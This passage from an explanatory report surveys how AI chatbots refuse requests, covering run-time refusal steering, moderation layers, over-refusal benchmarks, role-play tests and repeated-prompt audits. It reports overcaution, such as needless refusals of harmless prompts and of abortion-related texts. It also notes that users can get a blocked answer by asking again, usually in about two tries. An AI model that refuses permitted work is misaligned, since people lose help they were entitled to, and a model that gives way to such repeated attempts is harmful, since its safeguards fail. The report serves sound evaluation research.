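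The system added at most 10% to the time the models took to generate replies. It changed no answers on one test of school mathematics and lowered accuracy on a test of scientific knowledge by less than one percentage point. Chang and colleagues also report that it beat five rival methods at refusing harmful prompts, but one of those methods may not have been working properly. That method adds a refusal direction to the activations. Arditi and colleagues had used such a direction to increase refusals, but in this comparison the models answered nearly every harmful prompt and refused nearly every OR-Bench prompt.

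RISA would share two weaknesses with simpler filters when handling a love scene. It scores the request, not the text of the answer, so it would miss a scene that turned explicit after an innocent request. When it does intervene, it replaces the whole scene with a refusal, even if removing one paragraph would have been enough.

### Speed, precision and side effects

| Layer | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
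|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Low, because the model interprets the instruction in every conversation | Can change tone and content far from the intended topic |
| Filter on requests or answers | Days, or less for a simple one | Depends on how much context it uses | False alarms, lost conversations and, if staff review flagged text, lost privacy |
| Run-time correction such as RISA | Days, once labelled prompts exist | Good at adding refusals, poor at removing them | Replaces some safe answers |
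| Age or location setting | Quick to switch, slow to make reliable | Exact if the user's details are right | Wrongly restricts some adults and admits some minors |
| Earlier version of the model | About a day, if the company kept it | None, because everything changes back | Also loses any improvements made since |
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Can distinguish cases that other layers can't | May spread to other behaviour |

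The times are estimates based on the cases in this section and on OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update. An instruction suits a quick repair, as when OpenAI told Codex to stop mentioning goblins. It is a poor choice for content that must never appear, because Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained to comply may still comply when its system prompt tells it to refuse.

All the run-time layers are better at removing content than adding it. Luka could stop erotic role-play within days because a filter only has to recognise a message and block it. To restore it, Luka returned to an earlier version that could already write erotic role-play. OpenAI had no released version of ChatGPT designed to write explicit fiction for adults while avoiding the forbidden kinds, so it had to try to train one.

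The choice of layer also depends on who controls the model. RISA requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see. Latitude was in that position with GPT-3 in 2021. It could filter the model's inputs and outputs, but only OpenAI could retrain it.

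## Outside audits of what deployed chatbots refuse

Most outsiders have even less access to a chatbot than Latitude had to GPT-3. They can only send requests and record the answers. To measure refusals this way, an auditor needs a set of prompts, a rule for what counts as a refusal, a judge to apply the rule, and enough repeated runs to tell consistent behavior from chance.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

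If a user asks for an explicit love scene and receives a mild one, the answer could count as a refusal, half a refusal or a success, depending on the audit. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer that only offers an alternative as a full refusal. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of harmful requests, gives a partial or evasive answer half the score of a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and the mild scene would probably count as safe compliance.

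The judge can be a person or a language model. Three of the XSTest researchers labeled the answers by hand. Every answer got two labels, which matched 94% to 98% of the time. Larger audits use language models, whose labels match less often. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used two models to label the same 35,005 answers to harmful requests. They agreed on 89%, but Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955 answers as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 2,915, or 49% more. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance. Rates of under-refusal are therefore hard to compare between audits that use different judges.

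### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, which several of the training experiments used, has 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful ones. The harmless questions come in ten types, including questions with words that have two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), questions about violence in video games, and questions about private details of fictional characters. Small edits turned them into the harmful ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. The harmful questions expose models that do well on the harmless ones by answering everything.

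These were the refusal rates on the harmless questions in 2023:

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Without its safety prompt, the Mistral model complied with even the most dangerous requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful questions, and most of its needless refusals were of questions about fictional characters' private details. Meta dropped Llama 2's system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism appeared.

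XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and introduced a much larger, machine-generated test. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that sounded dangerous but were meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on which were safe. The test has 80,000 of these rewritten prompts in ten categories, including sexual content, plus 600 harmful prompts.

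The team estimates that up to 1.8% of the supposedly harmless prompts may be harmful, so a gap of about one percentage point between two models' refusal rates means little. The team also selected a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, which partly explains those models' high refusal rates on it.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts than earlier versions did, but were also less safe.

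### Both errors in more recent models

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 open models and found almost no relationship between them, with a correlation of −0.03. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
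| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can refuse few harmless prompts without giving unsafe answers to many harmful ones.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they measure safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted how many harmful prompts a model refused, and a model that refuses readily will score high on both this and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model could also do well by giving a harmless reply. The models differ too, since the earlier study included commercial ones. 21 models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

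Refusal rates also varied by the group a prompt mentioned, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, Llama 3 8B treated a user's statement of pride in being Jewish as potentially discriminatory.

Tests of commercial models from 2026 give more evidence about under-refusal than about over-refusal. On AIR-BENCH Live, average scores ran from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, where 1 means that the model refused every request. The moderation systems in front of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so these two scores don't show how either model would have responded, or how many harmless requests the same systems would block. Among the other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 0.89.

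*CAREBench* (2026) tested seven commercial models for child safety, running every prompt three times. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.4. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30% of the prompts. Chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, because it was much larger than the variation between runs.

### Romantic and sexual role-play

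*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how four leading chatbots responded to romantic and sexual requests in April and May 2025. Twenty prompts asked the chatbot to role-play, mostly as the user's girlfriend, with five prompts at each of four levels from romantic to graphic. Lai scored the answers from 0, for a complete rejection, to 4, for direct or strongly implied sexual activity.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including one to describe watching a sunset together. GPT-4o role-played the romantic scenes but steered more explicit requests towards milder content. Gemini 2.5 Flash went further, with mixed results at the third level, but refused all five graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was the least consistent, sometimes describing sexual touching after a promise to stay respectful. For one mildly suggestive prompt, the scores were 0 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o, and 4 for both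 Gemini and DeepSeek.

The differences between Claude and the others are too large to dismiss, but the finer comparisons are uncertain. A model that refused all five prompts, for instance, could still answer up to 45% of similar ones. The evidence on DeepSeek is also inconsistent. Lai quotes two different replies to the same prompt, one as a categorical refusal and the other as sexual content. For another prompt, Lai calls DeepSeek's reply explicit engagement but scores it only 1. DeepSeek may have answered the same prompt differently on different occasions, or the records may contain an error.

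The results also don't show which chatbots would write a love scene about two fictional characters. Claude declined to play a girlfriend but offered to help with other creative writing, and GPT-4o offered to write a romantic scene. Claude's refusal of the sunset scene counts as over-refusal only if Anthropic's rules allowed romantic role-play, and Lai did not examine whether they did.

Lai also asked eight educational questions, on subjects such as safe sex and consent, but used the 0–4 scale only for role-play. The study therefore does not show how often chatbots wrongly refuse to give sexual-health information.

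### The same prompt asked again

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an answer one time and a refusal the next. Suppose a model refuses a particular love scene 30% of the time. The chance of five matching outcomes in five tries is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.168 + 0.002 ≈ 17%

An auditor who sends the prompt five times will therefore see both an answer and a refusal 83% of the time. An auditor who sends it once will record either "answers" or "refuses", and either label is misleading because the chatbot does both.

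A single run of each prompt can still give a good average. With 1,000 prompts that the model refuses 30% of the time, the measured rate would usually fall within three percentage points of the true one. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) shows the difference between an average and a single case. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a survey as each of 627 personas, and repeated this with three random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. They counted any failure to give a valid answer as a refusal.

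Llama refused 52, 64 and 55 personas in the three runs, a fairly steady 8% to 10%. But it refused 107 personas at least once and only 17 every time. If its refusals had been due only to chance, it would have refused about 156 personas at least once and probably none all three times. Llama's refusals therefore depended partly on the persona and partly on chance.

To test whether models respond consistently to harmful requests, Larsen gave four open models the same 876 requests 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got at least two different kinds of response (refusal, partial answer or full compliance).

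This measure makes the models look less stable than they are, because one unusual answer out of 20 counts as a change. A model that refuses a prompt 98% of the time would show a change in about a third of these tests. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the remaining changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

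Still, one run was often enough at low temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common label for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. XSTest, OR-Bench and the audit of 21 models all used temperature 0, which makes their results easier to repeat, but users of a product with a higher temperature will see more variation.

The unstable prompts were mostly near the limits of the rules. In Larsen's analysis of Llama, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests for a love scene that might turn explicit would probably be more like the copyright requests, though Larsen did not test this. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones could be more stable.

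Users can take advantage of this variation by asking again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, the model fully complied at least once, and the median number of tries needed in those cases was about two. For content that a developer bans completely, a few runs without a failure are weak evidence that the ban holds. Even 300 such runs would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%.

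### The request reworded or translated

Changes in wording usually make refusals harder to predict than chance alone does. AIR-BENCH Live compares 14 models on its modernised prompts and on an older set from 2024, using the same judge and scoring. Safety scores averaged 0.06 lower on the newer prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.68 to 0.63 and GPT-4o from 0.58 to 0.56, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly. A model's average can therefore stay nearly the same under new wording, but it doesn't show how many individual requests changed from refusal to answer.

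Details that seem irrelevant can have larger effects. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Llama refused 61% of the personas without a high school education at least once, compared with 4% of those with some college. It refused 60% of those aged 15 to 18 at least once, compared with 7% of those aged 19 to 24. Age and education overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which detail mattered. But they suggest that who appears to be asking can change the response to a prompt about the same subject.

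Language can also change how a system refuses. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. They gave DeepSeek each text in English and in machine-translated Chinese. DeepSeek sometimes refused the English text in words, but it refused the Chinese text with an error code. This suggests that different mechanisms may handle the two languages.

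A simpler way to predict a refusal is to ask the model beforehand. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests this on four models. GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate, at 80%, partly because it predicted too many refusals.

The predictions were much worse near the boundary. On a sensitivity score where 0 means a model can't distinguish the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, GPT-5.2 fell from 1.78 on clearly safe requests to 0.51 on requests that were only probably safe. Asking a model whether it will refuse is therefore least useful for borderline requests, such as some love scenes, where users most need a prediction.

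### The same product months later

An audit can go out of date without anyone noticing if a developer changes a model but keeps its name, as Xiaomi did. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to repeat their test about every two weeks. It covers 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of subjects for opinion research, along with 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Refusal rates from July to September 2025 were low, as one would expect for encyclopaedia articles, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9%.

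GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, in line with OpenAI's announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals of texts about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion in early September, both without an announcement. If OpenAI's rules allow factual information about reproductive health, as its example about intercourse suggests, the abortion refusals were needless.

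Dai and colleagues point out that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication around the same time, and that the Israel refusals coincided with concern over the war in Gaza. Timing alone can't show that either event caused the change. Each topic also has only about ten articles, so a few random refusals could produce a visible jump. A real change in the system would be much more likely if the refusals continued over many rounds.

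In the first round, the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals was the length of the text. From mid-August, the researchers shortened texts refused for this reason and tried again. This change should have lowered the refusal rate, so it can't explain the rise for Israel, but it makes earlier and later totals harder to compare.

Models from the same developer may still behave similarly from one version to the next. Al Hasan and Biswas found that from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% on one test, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models consistently refused little. But the statistical tests were inconclusive because each family had so few versions. Commercial models can change more. In CAREBench, GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4. An audit of an older model may indicate a developer's general approach, but it is a poor guide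 to whether the current product will accept a particular request.

### Refusals late in a long conversation

Most audits send one request at a time. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) examines a single 86-turn conversation that Lee held in Korean in December 2025 with a commercial chatbot, given the pseudonym Model-Z. Lee labelled each turn as normal performance, a refusal that claimed inability, or a statement by the chatbot about its own role.

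The chatbot mostly performed normally for roughly the first 30 turns. For example, it analysed the Korean market for recruitment software in detail. Later it declined to make similar judgements about its own developer, saying that it had no access to internal documents. Refusals and statements about its role became more common as the conversation went on. Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity" and describes the chatbot's behaviour as shaped by RLHF.

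The conversation shows that the chatbot treated its developer differently from other companies at least some of the time. It can't show that its length mattered, because Lee asked more of the sensitive questions later. Lee also chose conversations that contained this kind of refusal and pressed the chatbot about its contradictions. To separate the effect of length from the effect of subject, an auditor would need to ask the same sensitive question many times, both in new conversations and at turn 80 of long ones, with judges who didn't know which kind of conversation each answer came from.

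Lee's mathematical model doesn't supply the missing evidence. It makes refusal more likely as "alignment pressure" A exceeds "competence" C:

tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + e^−β(A − C))

Lee estimated the gap between A and C for each turn from the labels, without measuring either one. Lee also chose a smoothing setting that gave the turns about the chatbot's role an average probability of about 0.5. Lee then treats probabilities near 0.5 as a sign that the chatbot was in an uncertain transition between states, which is circular because the chosen setting produced that average.

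The evidence about RLHF is weaker still, because a system prompt, a filter or example answers from supervised fine-tuning could also make a chatbot cautious about its developer. Lee also relies partly on the chatbot's own explanations, which are unreliable. In the limitations, Lee accepts that the study can't attribute the behaviour to reward models, training data or particular safeguards, which contradicts the stronger wording elsewhere in the paper. Testing the claim would require having the same conversation with versions of the model from before and after RLHF. The study also includes no sexual requests, so it offers no evidence on whether a chatbot becomes more or less likely to refuse a love scene as a conversation grows longer.

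### Tracing a refusal to a layer or a reward

Auditors can sometimes tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the system around it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, separates requests that the system blocks with an error or no output from those that the model declines in words. GPT-5 produced harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5, but mostly because it or its filters refused. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused in both ways, while GPT-4.1 refused only in words.

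An error code is fairly good evidence of a separate block, but a written apology could come from any layer. The programming interface also differs from the product most people use. To estimate what ChatGPT users would see, Dai and colleagues combined the model's answers with results from OpenAI's moderation tool. This method relies on an assumption about how ChatGPT works and leaves out settings such as the age estimate, which can restrict an adult's account.

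The reward behind a refusal is harder to identify. Al Hasan and Biswas note that models in the same family behave alike, and argue from this that the goals of later training affect refusals more than a model's size or architecture does. But models in a family also tend to share training data and example answers, so their similarity can't isolate the effect of the reward. Isolating it would require versions of one model that differ only in the reward. OpenAI trained such versions for its own experiments, but outsiders can't do this when they have only a commercial chatbot's answers.
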